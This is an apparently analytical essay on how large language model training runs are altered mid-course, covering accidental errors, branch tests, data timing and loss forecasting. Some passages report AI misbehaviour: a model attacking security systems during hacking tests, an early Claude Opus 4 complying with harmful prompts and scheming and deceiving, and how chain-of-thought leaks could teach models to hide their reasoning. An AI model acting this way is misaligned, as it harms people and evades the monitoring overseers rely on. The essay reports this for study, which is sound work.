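It is also unclear how much the pauses improved the models. OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI credits Astra's behavior to several long-running projects, from changes in pre-training to more consistent grading. The tests also took place in a simulation, and OpenAI published no comparison of Astra before and after the pause.

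### Accidental departures from the specification

Some runs deviate from their specification by mistake. Marin's engineers, for example, turned off their cap on update sizes, and developers of closed models have disclosed similar errors.

In tests in 2025, Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 would follow clearly harmful system prompts, the instructions that a business or developer places at the start of each conversation. Under one such prompt, the model tried to buy stolen identities and fentanyl. Anthropic then discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The company doesn't think this was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to its fine-tuning to solve the problem. Fortune (2025), however, reported that restoring the dataset largely fixed it. Anthropic corrected the problem before release,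 and the final model complied with such prompts about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

The error still affected the safety testing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributes this behavior largely, but not entirely, to the same problem with harmful prompts. Anthropic had no Apollo results for the finished model and relied on similar tests of its own.

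Opus 4 also had a fault in its pre-training data, which contained about 150,000 transcripts from an Anthropic experiment on AI deception. The transcripts lacked the prompts that explained the fictional setting, so the model sometimes treated the fiction as true and referred to an invented chicken company. Anthropic didn't repeat the pre-training. It added examples that paired prompts from the experiment with normal answers, which removed most of the behaviour. Anthropic could also no longer use the experiment as a reliable test of the new model.

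A third kind of error involves the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intent, and they try to keep it out of the scoring because training could otherwise teach the model to hide its reasoning. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that some of its runs had accidentally trained on this text because of errors in the configuration of its environments. It added technical safeguards when it rebuilt the software in April. It doesn't mention retraining any affected model.

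The fullest public account of the error's scale is a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which cites Anthropic's own risk report for a figure of about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller, separate leak occurred near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

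Redwood Research argues that a reviewer who checked 100 random examples of what the graders saw would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that all 100 examples would look fine is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller leak affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. The organisation also suggests an automatic test that alters only the reasoning in an attempt and checks whether the score changes. Any change beyond random variation would reveal a leak.

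A developer can also describe a run wrongly afterward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. A correction dated 24 November 2025 explains that the training data had also included the public test set. The correction also replaced the original scores, which came from that test set, with results on a semi-private set that Anthropic had not used in training.

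## What an intervention leaves in the finished model

Engineers change a run because they expect a better model, or at least a usable one. To find out whether the change worked, they would have to compare the finished model with the one the unchanged run would have produced, which almost never exists. Most of the evidence on lasting effects comes from small language models, and the rest from one large game-playing system.

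### The ideal test and its cost

In a clean test of an intervention, engineers copy the run at a checkpoint, change one thing in the copy, and train both branches to the planned end on the same text in the same order. The branches share everything up to that checkpoint, so any later difference comes from the change or from chance.

Even identical branches drift apart, so the engineers also have to repeat each branch. If the scores of identical runs scatter with a standard deviation of σ, and each branch has r repeats, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

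σ × √(2/r)

If results vary between repeat runs with a standard deviation of one point, and each branch is run once, a difference between branches has to reach about 2.8 points to stand out from chance. Running each branch three times lowers this threshold to about 1.6 points.

Training a control branch at full scale takes a lot of compute. The K2 Team switched the flagship's data mixture after 7.05 trillion tokens. A control branch that kept the old mixture would have needed another 8.05 trillion, more than half of all pre-training. Running each branch three times would have added about 40 trillion tokens, or more than two and a half complete pre-training runs. A forecast of the final loss, published before launch, can partly replace the missing control, but it can't show how the unchanged model would have behaved.

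Training a branch without the change is not always worthwhile. Marin 32B would have ended up broken without QK-Norm, so it would be more useful to compare it with a new run that used QK-Norm from the first step.

### OpenAI Five and the run from scratch

OpenAI once did a fresh run of this kind. Between June 2018 and April 2019, it trained OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of about 159 million parameters that learned by playing against itself. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019.

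The project changed constantly during those ten months. The engineers revised the training process and the network, added parts of the game one by one, and had to follow the publisher's updates, including one that they adopted eight days before the championship match. To avoid starting again each time, they developed a kind of warm start that they called surgery. In the simplest case, the new network had to behave exactly like the old one:

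π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

The aim is for the new network's rule for choosing actions, π̂, to match the old network's rule, π, for any observation o of the game. For example, engineers can give a layer an extra input with weights of zero, which leaves the output unchanged until training adjusts those weights. For some changes to the game, only an approximate match was possible.

After the match, the team trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using the final versions of the game, network and settings throughout.

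| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Duration | 10 months, including 180 days of training | "2 months" |
| Surgeries | more than 20, plus many failed attempts | none |
| Outcome | beat the world champions, but its skill levelled off | won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it |

A petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. Rerun's duration is uncertain because Berner and colleagues also give its dates as 18 May to 12 June 2019, only 25 days.

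Rerun became much stronger with about a fifth of the computation. But it relied on settings the team had discovered during the ten-month run, so nobody could have launched it at the start. Berner and colleagues estimate that starting again after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months, although they would have made fewer changes in practice. If each restart took 25 days, the total would be about 16 months, which is still much longer than the original run.

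Surgery preserved OpenAI Five's skill at each change, yet the patched system levelled off below the one trained from scratch. This should worry teams that patch their runs, because a network can perform as well as before right after a change and still have less room to improve. Marin's loss returned to its old level within about 10 billion tokens of the switch to QK-Norm, but the switch could still have limited how far the model could improve. Berner and colleagues did not isolate the cause of OpenAI Five's plateau, which may have been surgery, the months of training under older rules and settings, or both.

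Language-model developers usually can't check their work with so little compute. OpenAI could stop Rerun as soon as it had clearly overtaken the old system, but a language model retrained from scratch has to process its trillions of tokens again, so it takes about as much compute as the original.

### Retraining a short stretch on altered text

A much cheaper option is to branch for only a few hundred steps. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, to test how particular documents affect what a model learns. The method has four steps:

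1. Choose questions that the model first answers correctly at a certain checkpoint and still answers correctly at a set later point.
2. Find related documents in the text the model read just before that checkpoint.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones, load the preceding checkpoint with its optimizer state, and repeat the stretch with everything else unchanged.
4. Repeat the same stretch with the original text as a control, and compare the answers.

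The repeated stretches were 500 steps long for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. One experiment used a keyword search to find the 1,000 documents most relevant to each question. The table shows the share of the chosen questions that the models answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Test | Original text (%) | Related documents replaced (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
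| 1B | MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | −13.8 |
| 1B | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 88.7 | 70.2 | −18.5 |
| 1B | SciQ (science exam questions) | 89.8 | 48.3 | −41.5 |
| 7B | MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | −38.0 |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | −12.7 |
| 7B | SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | −30.0 |

Searching with trained text embeddings instead of keywords produced smaller drops, of 3.8 to 30.4 points. The models still scored far above the 25% to 28% that comes from always picking the most common answer, so earlier text, or related documents that the search missed, must have contributed.

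A separate experiment with simple facts, such as the capital of France, shows how narrow these effects can be. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed at least 30 points above the baseline, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. The models completely failed to learn the chosen facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, up to 44% of the text.

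A small change in the training data can greatly affect what a model knows about the subject of that data while barely changing its average score. A team that skips a hundred batches or removes a faulty file could miss such an effect if it checks only overall benchmarks.

The researchers chose only questions that the original model had answered correctly at that checkpoint. In the control runs, which repeated the stretch from the same starting point with the same batches, the models got only 78% to 90% of them right. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation between identical runs to unavoidable noise from spreading the work across many GPUs. So even a rollback that changes nothing in the recipe can change which questions a model answers correctly.

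These measurements come from right after the altered stretch, very early in training, when the models were learning most of these facts. Nobody trained the altered branches to the end. The models would probably learn many of the missing facts from later text, so the drops in the table are weak evidence about the finished model.

### How much runs differ by chance

Comparing runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices, gives a broader measure of how much results vary by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size used the same recipe and about 300 billion tokens of the same text, but they started from different weights and grouped the text into different batches.

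Average scores were mostly stable across seeds. Individual answers were much less stable, which the researchers measured with Cohen's κ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, two models with that κ disagree on about three questions in eight, though they can have the same score. These weak models must often have been guessing, and stronger ones would probably agree more.

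Two of the fifty runs ended with scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs with loss spikes. This supports rolling back after serious spikes, but it is only a correlation in two runs, and a bad starting point may have caused both the spikes and the unusual scores.

Variation between seeds probably overstates the noise in a branch test, because two branches share their early weights and text. Repeats from the same checkpoint, like those of Nadkarni and colleagues, are a closer match. The standard deviation between their repeats ranged from 0.6 to 6.5 points. Most of the drops they found are far outside that range, but the smallest, 3.8 points, is only a little more than twice its standard error.

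By this standard, many comparisons from real runs are weak. For example, Marin's Mantis stage beat the discarded Bison stage by 2.2 points on average, but the team ran each stage only once. The gap may be real, and some gains on single tests were much larger, but nobody has measured how much the scores of two Mantis runs would differ.

### When new data arrives

Many mid-run changes introduce data that the model would otherwise have seen earlier, later or never. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) tested such changes in models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 128 billion tokens. The runs started on ordinary web text and mixed in a specialised source from a certain point on. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on small sets of examples and measured the loss on similar held-out examples.

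The largest model's loss on Python code was 1.888 when code made up 20% of its training data from about 12.6 billion tokens onwards, compared with 2.174 for a model trained only on web text. This means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 15% instead of 11%. A 12% share of mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Instruction examples, general question-and-answer text and better web text changed neither loss by more than 0.001. The effects of code and mathematics were far larger than these three sources' effects, which are a rough measure of chance because the sources were largely irrelevant to the two tasks.

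Liu and colleagues also varied the starting point and the share of code in their 70-million and 160-million-parameter models. At the earliest start, a share of 80% gave the lowest loss on code. At the latest, after 105 billion tokens, 80% was much worse than 10%. A larger share did not make up for a later start. Loss was lowest in a run with 10% code after 42 billion tokens, higher in one with 20% after 63 billion, and higher still in one with 30% after 84 billion, even though the later runs trained on more code (about 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens, compared with 8.6 billion).

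In these experiments, data mixtures with the same totals produced different results. This matters for a team that tries to correct its mixture partway through training. The K2 Team, for example, chose the flagship's second mixture so that the totals would match those of its smaller models.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a network becomes less adaptable as training continues. A simpler possible explanation is that the learning rate fell during training. It followed a cosine curve, and if that curve ended near zero, the rate was about 98% of its peak at the earliest point where code was added, 26% after 84 billion tokens and 8% after 105 billion. At such low rates, code added late has little influence, however much of it there is. Marin 8B's team avoided this problem by raising the learning rate tenfold when it added new web text. The experiments didn't test raising the rate again, so it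 is unclear how much of the penalty for a late start a team could avoid.

The mixture also affected forgetting. A 160-million-parameter model that switched entirely to code after 83 billion tokens was trained on about 45 billion tokens of code, roughly twice as many as the model with a 20% share of code from early on. It still had higher loss on both code (2.219 compared with 2.134) and ordinary web text (5.369 compared with 5.079).

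Safety data may follow a different pattern. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web documents with explanations of the danger, turned the worst into examples of refusals, and in some runs inserted a warning marker into the text. They added these altered documents at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never, and the models read only safe text until then.

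The best time to introduce the altered documents depended on how the researchers generated text from the finished model. With ordinary random sampling, the models that received the documents after 20% or 60% of training complied least often with harmful requests, and the model that never received them complied most often. With software that drops any continuation likely to lead to the warning marker, introducing the documents at the start of training worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker meant.

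The best time to intervene is less clear when the model is later fine-tuned on harmless school mathematics, which can weaken its refusals. Sam and colleagues give 20% to 60% in their summary but 0% or 20% when describing the results for ordinary sampling, so only 20% fits both.

They also tested general ability:

| Altered documents start after | Average of seven tests (%) | GSM8K (%) | TriviaQA (general knowledge, %) |
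|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| never | 36.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The averages differ by at most 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. The drop in the TriviaQA score from 12.7 to 5.8 is harder to attribute to chance. Sam and colleagues conclude that early safety data did not obviously harm ability and may have improved it.

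An early start also means more altered text, so the experiment can't fully separate timing from amount. Amount alone can't explain the results with ordinary sampling, though, because the models with the most altered text were not the safest. A bigger weakness is that the five random seeds behind the error ranges appear to cover only text generation. The results with the filtering software, which involves no random sampling, have no ranges. If the researchers trained only one model per starting point, some of the differences in safety may be random variation between training runs, like the variation between seeds in *PolyPythias*.

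### Scores that fell while the loss did not

All these comparisons assume that a checkpoint's score is typical of the run around it, which may not be true. In *K2-Horizon*, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score fell by about 28 points at step 20,000 of the 55,000-step first mid-training stage, without a loss spike. By the next evaluated checkpoint, the score had passed its earlier level. *K2-Horizon* also reports smaller dips of the same kind in the flagship model, on a set of hard reasoning problems and a set of short programming tasks.

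A loss monitor can miss such a drop because it averages over every token. If a benchmark depends on a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens rises by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.0002. The flagship's loss ordinarily fluctuated by about 0.012, sixty times as much, so no threshold on the average could detect the change.

The K2 Team does not explain the dips. The small model's weights may have been jittering, since its learning rate was still at about two thirds of its peak at step 20,000. To allow for such jitter, the team started the flagship's mid-training from the average of four checkpoints, saved 1,500 steps apart, instead of from the last one. Jitter is a less likely cause of the flagship's dips, because they came in the final stage of mid-training, when the learning rate was at its lowest. Alternatively, the model may have briefly answered in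 a format that the scoring software could not read.

Whatever its cause, the small model's dip seems to have had no lasting effect on its scores on these tests. If engineers had rolled back the run when they saw the dip, they would have discarded training to fix a problem that went away on its own. If they had ended the run at that step, they would have released a much worse model. If a branch test had compared two runs only at that checkpoint, the dip could have hidden or reversed almost any real effect.

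Scores can also vary by several points between end-of-stage checkpoints. On the short programming tasks, the flagship scored 85.8 after the first mid-training stage, then 92.0, 87.6 and 93.8. An engineer who saw only the second and third scores might have concluded that the third stage's data was harmful. Averaging the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints would make this mistake less likely, and it takes far less compute than repeating a run.

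### What small models leave open

The controlled experiments cover only part of what happens in a large run. The seed study used models of up to 410 million parameters and the data-timing studies up to 1.7 billion, while the K2 flagship has about 375 billion. Nadkarni and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model, but for only 150 steps at a time.

Effects found in small models may reverse in larger ones. For example, the data mixture that did best in the K2 Team's 1.5-billion-parameter runs came last of three in the team's forecast for 32 billion parameters. Adding code late in training might do less harm to a large network with more room to adapt, or more harm if the network has already settled.

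Chance may also matter more in larger models. In the seed study, loss spikes appeared only at the largest size, and the Allen Institute found that its larger models had more jumps in the loss and gradient norm. If spikes push a model away from the usual result, two frontier runs with the same recipe could differ more than the small models suggest. The closest evidence comes from ten 7-billion-parameter runs that differ only in their seeds. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the checkpoints from these runs are not public, and each run covered 210 billion tokens, less than 2% of the flagship's pre-training.

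The data-timing runs are also too short to reveal slow effects. Marin 32B's spikes became unmanageable only after 2.7 trillion tokens, more than four times the length of the longest of those runs. An intervention that seems harmless after 100 billion tokens could still cause trouble much later.

Post-training makes the finished model even harder to predict. Liu and colleagues compared models trained with and without an early share of code, and found that fine-tuning on Python made their internal activity highly similar, though their losses on the task still differed. In a commercial model, months of post-training could hide a pre-training change in the same way, or bring out a previously invisible effect. Developers of closed models may have run full-size branch tests to find out, but none has published one.

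Outsiders could run a shorter version of the test on the K2 flagship, using the checkpoints, data and code that the K2 Team released. The switch to the second data mixture is a convenient place to branch because the team discarded the optimizer state there, so an outsider would need only the weights. Two branches of 10,000 steps, one with each mixture, would use about 0.67 trillion tokens, or 4% of the flagship's pre-training. They would show how the new data changed the model in the short term, but not whether the difference lasted to the end of the run.

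## How much of the finished model was planned

Outsiders can rarely compare a finished model with the one an undisturbed run would have produced, but they can often compare it with what its developers planned. Many teams plan only the procedure, meaning the steps the engineers will take, or only the outcome, meaning how good the model will be and at what.

Marin set a target for its first large run but did not plan the run's phases. Co-founder David Hall recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the aim was to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model. Marin 8B equalled or beat it on 16 of 19 tests. Arcee scheduled the data mixtures for Trinity Large in advance but was unsure of the result. In Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, a team member recalls thinking that they would either get a great base model or "fall flat on our faces with a tired wallet".

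Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a whole development process as "a hill-climbing machine". Hill climbing means keeping each change that improves the result. The procedure is exact, but nobody knows at the start what the final result will be.

Matching Llama was an aim, which is weaker than a forecast because a team that misses an aim hasn't necessarily made a false claim about the finished model.

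### Degrees of planning

The changes in the earlier sections fall into five grades, according to how much the team had decided at launch. With a fixed schedule, the team has decided both the change and its timing. With a preset rule, it has decided the response and the condition that triggers it, but does not know whether or when that condition will arise. An open option is a change the team expects it may make and leaves to later judgement. An unforeseen decision is one nobody had in mind at launch. An unnoticed departure is a difference between the intended recipe and the actual run that nobody chose.

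| Degree of planning | Documented change | What the team had settled at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Trinity Large moved to its second and third data mixtures | the mixtures, their order and their relative lengths |
| Preset rule | the K2 monitor sent the flagship back to a checkpoint after a wide loss spike | the test and the response |
| Preset rule | Ling-Plus's software skipped an update and retried the batch | the test and the response |
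| Open option | LLM-jp ended each phase at a checkpoint that it picked during the run | an upper limit on the number of steps |
| Open option | the K2 flagship got a new data mixture after 7.05 trillion tokens | probably that the mixture would change, but not the new shares |
| Open option | Marin 8B moved to Nemotron-CC | that new data sets would join the mixture when ready |
| Unforeseen decision | Marin 32B got QK-Norm at step 80,000 | a network without it |
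| Unforeseen decision | OPT-175B's engineers lowered the learning rate whenever the loss diverged | a straight-line decline |
| Unforeseen decision | Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview | environments that turned out to reward unwanted habits |
| Unnoticed departure | Marin 32B trained for a while without its cap on update sizes | no cap, since the team added it during the run |
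| Unnoticed departure | early versions of Claude Opus 4 missed a fine-tuning dataset | a fine-tuning mix that included it |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Marin's team had considered QK-Norm before launch, so adding it counts as unforeseen only because they had not planned it as a fallback.

The same component can also be planned to different degrees at different points in a run. Trinity Large's recipe included a penalty on large output logits. A bug disabled the penalty, which was an unnoticed departure from the plan, and the team later chose a much weaker setting for it, which was an unforeseen decision. Someone who compared only a list of the recipe's components with the finished model would find the penalty in both and conclude that the run had gone to plan.

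### Faults that nobody noticed

Marin's retrospectives are unusually frank about errors that the team found late or by accident. One concerned the positions of words. The network encodes positions by rotating pairs of entries in each token's query and key vectors, and the angle for pair i is

angle = position × θ^(−2i/d)

where d is the length of the vector and θ is a fixed number. Llama 2 used a θ of 10,000 and Llama 3 uses 500,000. For a pair halfway along the vector, two tokens 100 positions apart differ by 57 degrees under the older setting and by about 8 under the newer one.

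The 8B model began training with the older value, although Marin had meant to copy Llama 3.1. The team noticed only after about 2.7 trillion tokens, a fifth of the run, and the network then had to adjust to the new angles. The retrospective describes no lasting harm, but nobody trained a model with the right value throughout for comparison.

At about the same point, the team began testing a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights, which jitter at a high learning rate. The average follows the rule

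average ← 0.995 × average + 0.005 × weights

and so covers roughly the last 200 steps. Hall had accidentally swapped the two numbers. The "average" was then 99.5% the latest weights, and the tests showed almost no difference between the two. This error left the model itself untouched, but for a while it gave the engineers a worse view of the run they were steering.

Marin introduced the update cap on the 32B run only at step 72,233. Because the cap was accidentally switched off, it may have been active for as few as 1,800 of the next 7,800 steps, after which the team gave up on the original network. The finished model's training includes the stretch without the cap.

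The weak shuffle was used for much longer. Marin replaced it only for the final Mantis stage, so the finished 32B model was trained on 5.36 of its 6.44 trillion tokens, or 83%, in an order the team later judged inadequate. How much this harmed the model is unknown.

Nobody chose these faults, so they were not mid-run interventions, but the corrections were. The faults also show the limits of a published recipe as evidence. A careful reader of the 32B settings would have learned that the software shuffled the data, but would have had to run the shuffle to find out how badly it worked.

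Marin's team tried to catch such faults earlier when it prepared its next big run, which was for a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes spending the month before launch using the hardware as heavily as possible and reading plots by hand, hoping to find surprises. One was a numerical error that made the output layer's weights collapse. The error occurred in about one run in ten and, in those runs, on about one step in 10,000.

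A trial of 5,000 steps would have had only a 4% chance of revealing it:

0.1 × (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.04

The full run took about 390,000 steps, so if it had happened to be one of the affected runs, the error would have occurred about 39 times.

The team found another unexpected problem by testing learning rates above the planned value. Its optimizer held the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, and the team had applied it to the word embeddings as well. In a small test network, the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median at the planned rate, about 60 times the median when the rate was 20% higher, and about 700 times when it was 40% higher. The recipe had looked fine but left almost no margin for a higher learning rate, so the team stopped using that optimizer for the embeddings before launch.

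### The test for adaptive clinical trials

Medicine has an established way to separate planned from unplanned changes. In an adaptive clinical trial, researchers may alter the trial while it is under way, for example by stopping early or dropping a dose. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) requires "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the design", based on data that accumulate from the trial's participants. A full plan specifies when and how many times the researchers will look at the data, what they may change, and the rule for deciding on changes from the data.

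A trial of a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed at the usual 5% threshold. If the researchers check the results halfway and again at the end, and declare success if either check passes, the chance rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced checks, it is about 14%. Researchers who plan two checks can use a threshold of 2.9% at each, which brings the total back to 5%. They can't make that correction if they decide to look again only after seeing the first result.

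Few of the documented changes to training runs pass this test. The K2 monitor's automatic restarts and Ling-Plus's rule for skipping and retrying pass, because the developers set both the condition and the response beforehand. Trinity Large's data schedule was planned but not adaptive, since it did not depend on how the run was going. The K2 engineers' choices of how far to rewind a stuck run fail, as does the K2 flagship's second mixture, because the teams expected to have to make a decision but had no rule for making it.

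The Marin 8B team did what the rule for trials exists to prevent, in a small but clear case. It looked at accumulating data, made a change and explained the mixed result afterwards. In the first phase of training, the learning rate dipped for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 so that the team could see how good the model would be after a decline. Around step 200,000, Hall grew worried that the loss on held-out text was improving too slowly, and the team changed to a dip of 2,000 steps in every 20,000, which kept the share of steps spent in dips at 10%. The loss then fell on the held-out web text that most resembled the training data and rose on several other collections, including Reddit posts. The team traced the rise to a space at the end of some of the test documents.

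The comparison has limits because a training run is meant to produce a model, not to test a claim about a treatment. An unplanned change can ruin a trial, but it can improve a model, as QK-Norm did. The trial standard is relevant to training when a team makes a claim, for instance that a new mixture helped or that it knew in advance how the model would turn out. Medical device regulators have already extended the idea to software by letting makers file a predetermined plan for later changes.

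### Whether a plan to adapt is still a plan

Marin's team would probably dispute that its 8B run was unplanned. The team meant to keep adding new data and techniques as training went on, and called this process "Tootsie Roll" after a sweet whose makers mix some of the previous day's batch into each new one. The 32B retrospective describes the approach as "start training, instrument heavily, and make evidence-driven changes mid-flight".

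It is reasonable to call this a plan. Data, hardware and time were all likely to change, so a team that committed to its launch recipe would have been committing to a worse model. Marin decided beforehand to adapt, explained why, and then did so. On this view, the switch to Nemotron-CC carried out the plan.

Such a plan excludes almost nothing. The team expected to add data, training techniques "and whatever else", which covers the changes it made to the batch size, the learning-rate cycle, the position settings and the length of the run. It would also have covered a run that went in a completely different direction, so the plan gives an outsider no information about the finished model.

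Marin's process did have one firm rule. The team would patch the 32B model rather than start again, and this shaped the finished model. Marin jokingly stated the rule in its June 2025 post as "No flop left behind" (a flop is a single arithmetic operation).

A team could write down much more than this and still be free to adapt. Before launch, Marin's 32B team could have recorded that loss spikes were acceptable if the loss returned to its old level within, say, 500 steps, and that if the loss twice failed to recover, the team would stop adjusting the optimizer and add QK-Norm. It could also have required a search for test questions in any new data source before adding it, and limited repairs to 5% of the tokens. These numbers are invented, but the team already knew about QK-Norm, so it could have set a rule in advance for the largest change in the run, which was instead an unforeseen decision.

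Written triggers cover only failures that someone anticipated. A rule that counted spikes would not have fired when the experts collapsed in Arcee's first attempts at Trinity Large. Limits are more robust than triggers, since a cap on the tokens used for repairs applies whatever the failure is.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources people draw on when they act, and do not determine what they do. In her example, a canoeist studies a set of rapids from above and picks a route, but once in the water responds to the currents with skill and habit. Planning the route still helps, because it puts the canoeist in a good position to improvise.

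This describes large training runs well. Marin's checkpoints, detailed logs and open-ended learning-rate plateau were the equivalent of a good position. On Suchman's account, the QK-Norm patch would not be a failure of planning. But engineers, unlike canoeists in a river, can pause, return to a saved checkpoint and take a few days to decide, so they have less excuse for not writing down their next move before they are in trouble. And even if no plan fully determines what people do, some plans narrow it far more than others, and an outsider needs to know how much a given plan does.

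### Forecasting the loss

A team can leave parts of the procedure open and still commit itself to an outcome, by publishing a forecast before the run. The usual forecast is of the final loss, because loss falls smoothly as training grows. In a common form,

loss = c + a × C^(−b)

where C is the computation used and a, b and c come from a fit to small runs. Suppose runs that use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation reach losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.46 (invented figures). The gain shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase, from 0.30 to 0.24. If that continues, the loss approaches 1.50, and a run 300 times larger than the biggest of the three should reach about 2.05.

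A forecast can be very close in loss and still be far off in efficiency. On this curve, a 1% error in the predicted loss corresponds to about 48% more computation, and a 0.2% error to about 8%.

OpenAI made the best-known early claim to have predicted a large model's performance in advance. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presented a curve that accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. The curve was fitted to models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI published the prediction together with the result, so outsiders have to trust that the company made the prediction before it knew the result and did not adjust it afterward.

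Marin has published its forecasts in advance. Its Delphi project trained a family of models with one recipe that sets the full configuration for any computation budget, so all the points on the scaling curve follow the same rule. Marin reports that its forecast for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 1/300 of the run's computation.

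A harder case followed in spring 2026, when the team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 before launch. Hall and Dial both put the result within 1% of that forecast. According to a summary published with Liang's post, the run also beat the forecast, which would put the final loss between about 2.230 and 2.252.

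Dial reports no loss spikes in that run or in the next one, which trained a 67-billion-parameter model called Snowball on 10 trillion tokens and also landed within 1% of its target. He marks two changes on Snowball's loss curve, a shift in the data mixture and an increase in the length of text the model handles at once, from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000. He marks none for the 129B model, so its run is the cleaner test of a forecast, though it was much shorter.

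The 535-billion-parameter run began in August 2026 and finished pre-training on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens. Its recipe was far more definite than that of the 8B run. The learning rate rose for 1% of the steps and then fell in a straight line to 5% of its peak, a shape that requires a planned length. The peak itself came from a rule fitted to smaller runs:

peak rate ∝ √B / (T^0.346 × d^0.345)

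Here B is the number of tokens per batch, T the number in the whole run and d the width of the network. If the team had planned for half as many tokens, the rule would have given a learning rate about 27% higher. If the run had ended early or late, its learning rate would therefore have been wrong from the start, whereas the 8B team could stop or continue as it liked.

The team chose the data mixture just as systematically. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how they sorted the text into 200 groups by topic and quality, ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures, and fitted a regression that estimates benchmark scores from the share of each group. By early September the run was going so smoothly that Hall called it boring. He wrote that, because of the team's methods, "we know almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before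 training starts.

Even so, the loss curve marks five changes made during the run: a new method of passing tokens between the GPUs that hold the experts, an update to the data mixture, a second phase of the mixture, and two increases in text length, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. The length increases look scheduled, since Snowball had a schedule for them too. The team had probably left open the option of a new token-passing method, since Dial recalls asking every week before launch how much they could expect to speed up the run after it had started. The name "phase 2" suggests a plan for the data as well, but the earlier update could be anything from a scheduled switch to a correction.

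Those changes limit what the forecast can show. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, describes a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a standard set of held-out texts. It calls this a lower bound because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. A result better than the forecast could therefore come from the improvements or from a forecast that was too cautious, and only a worse result would clearly count against the forecast. The team could have reduced this ambiguity by registering a new forecast before each change, supported by a few more small runs.

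A team that has forecast the loss at each point in training can also decide in advance how far the loss may deviate from the forecast before someone intervenes. This is better than deciding during the run because the curve looks worrying.

### Why a predicted loss does not predict behaviour

Hall's phrase "what model we'll be getting" is accurate for the loss, but much less so for what the model will do. The K2 Team's evaluations showed that test scores can drop sharply while the average loss stays on course. The loss also depends on the text, and Dial warns that Snowball's loss is not directly comparable to the 129B model's because Snowball was trained on more code.

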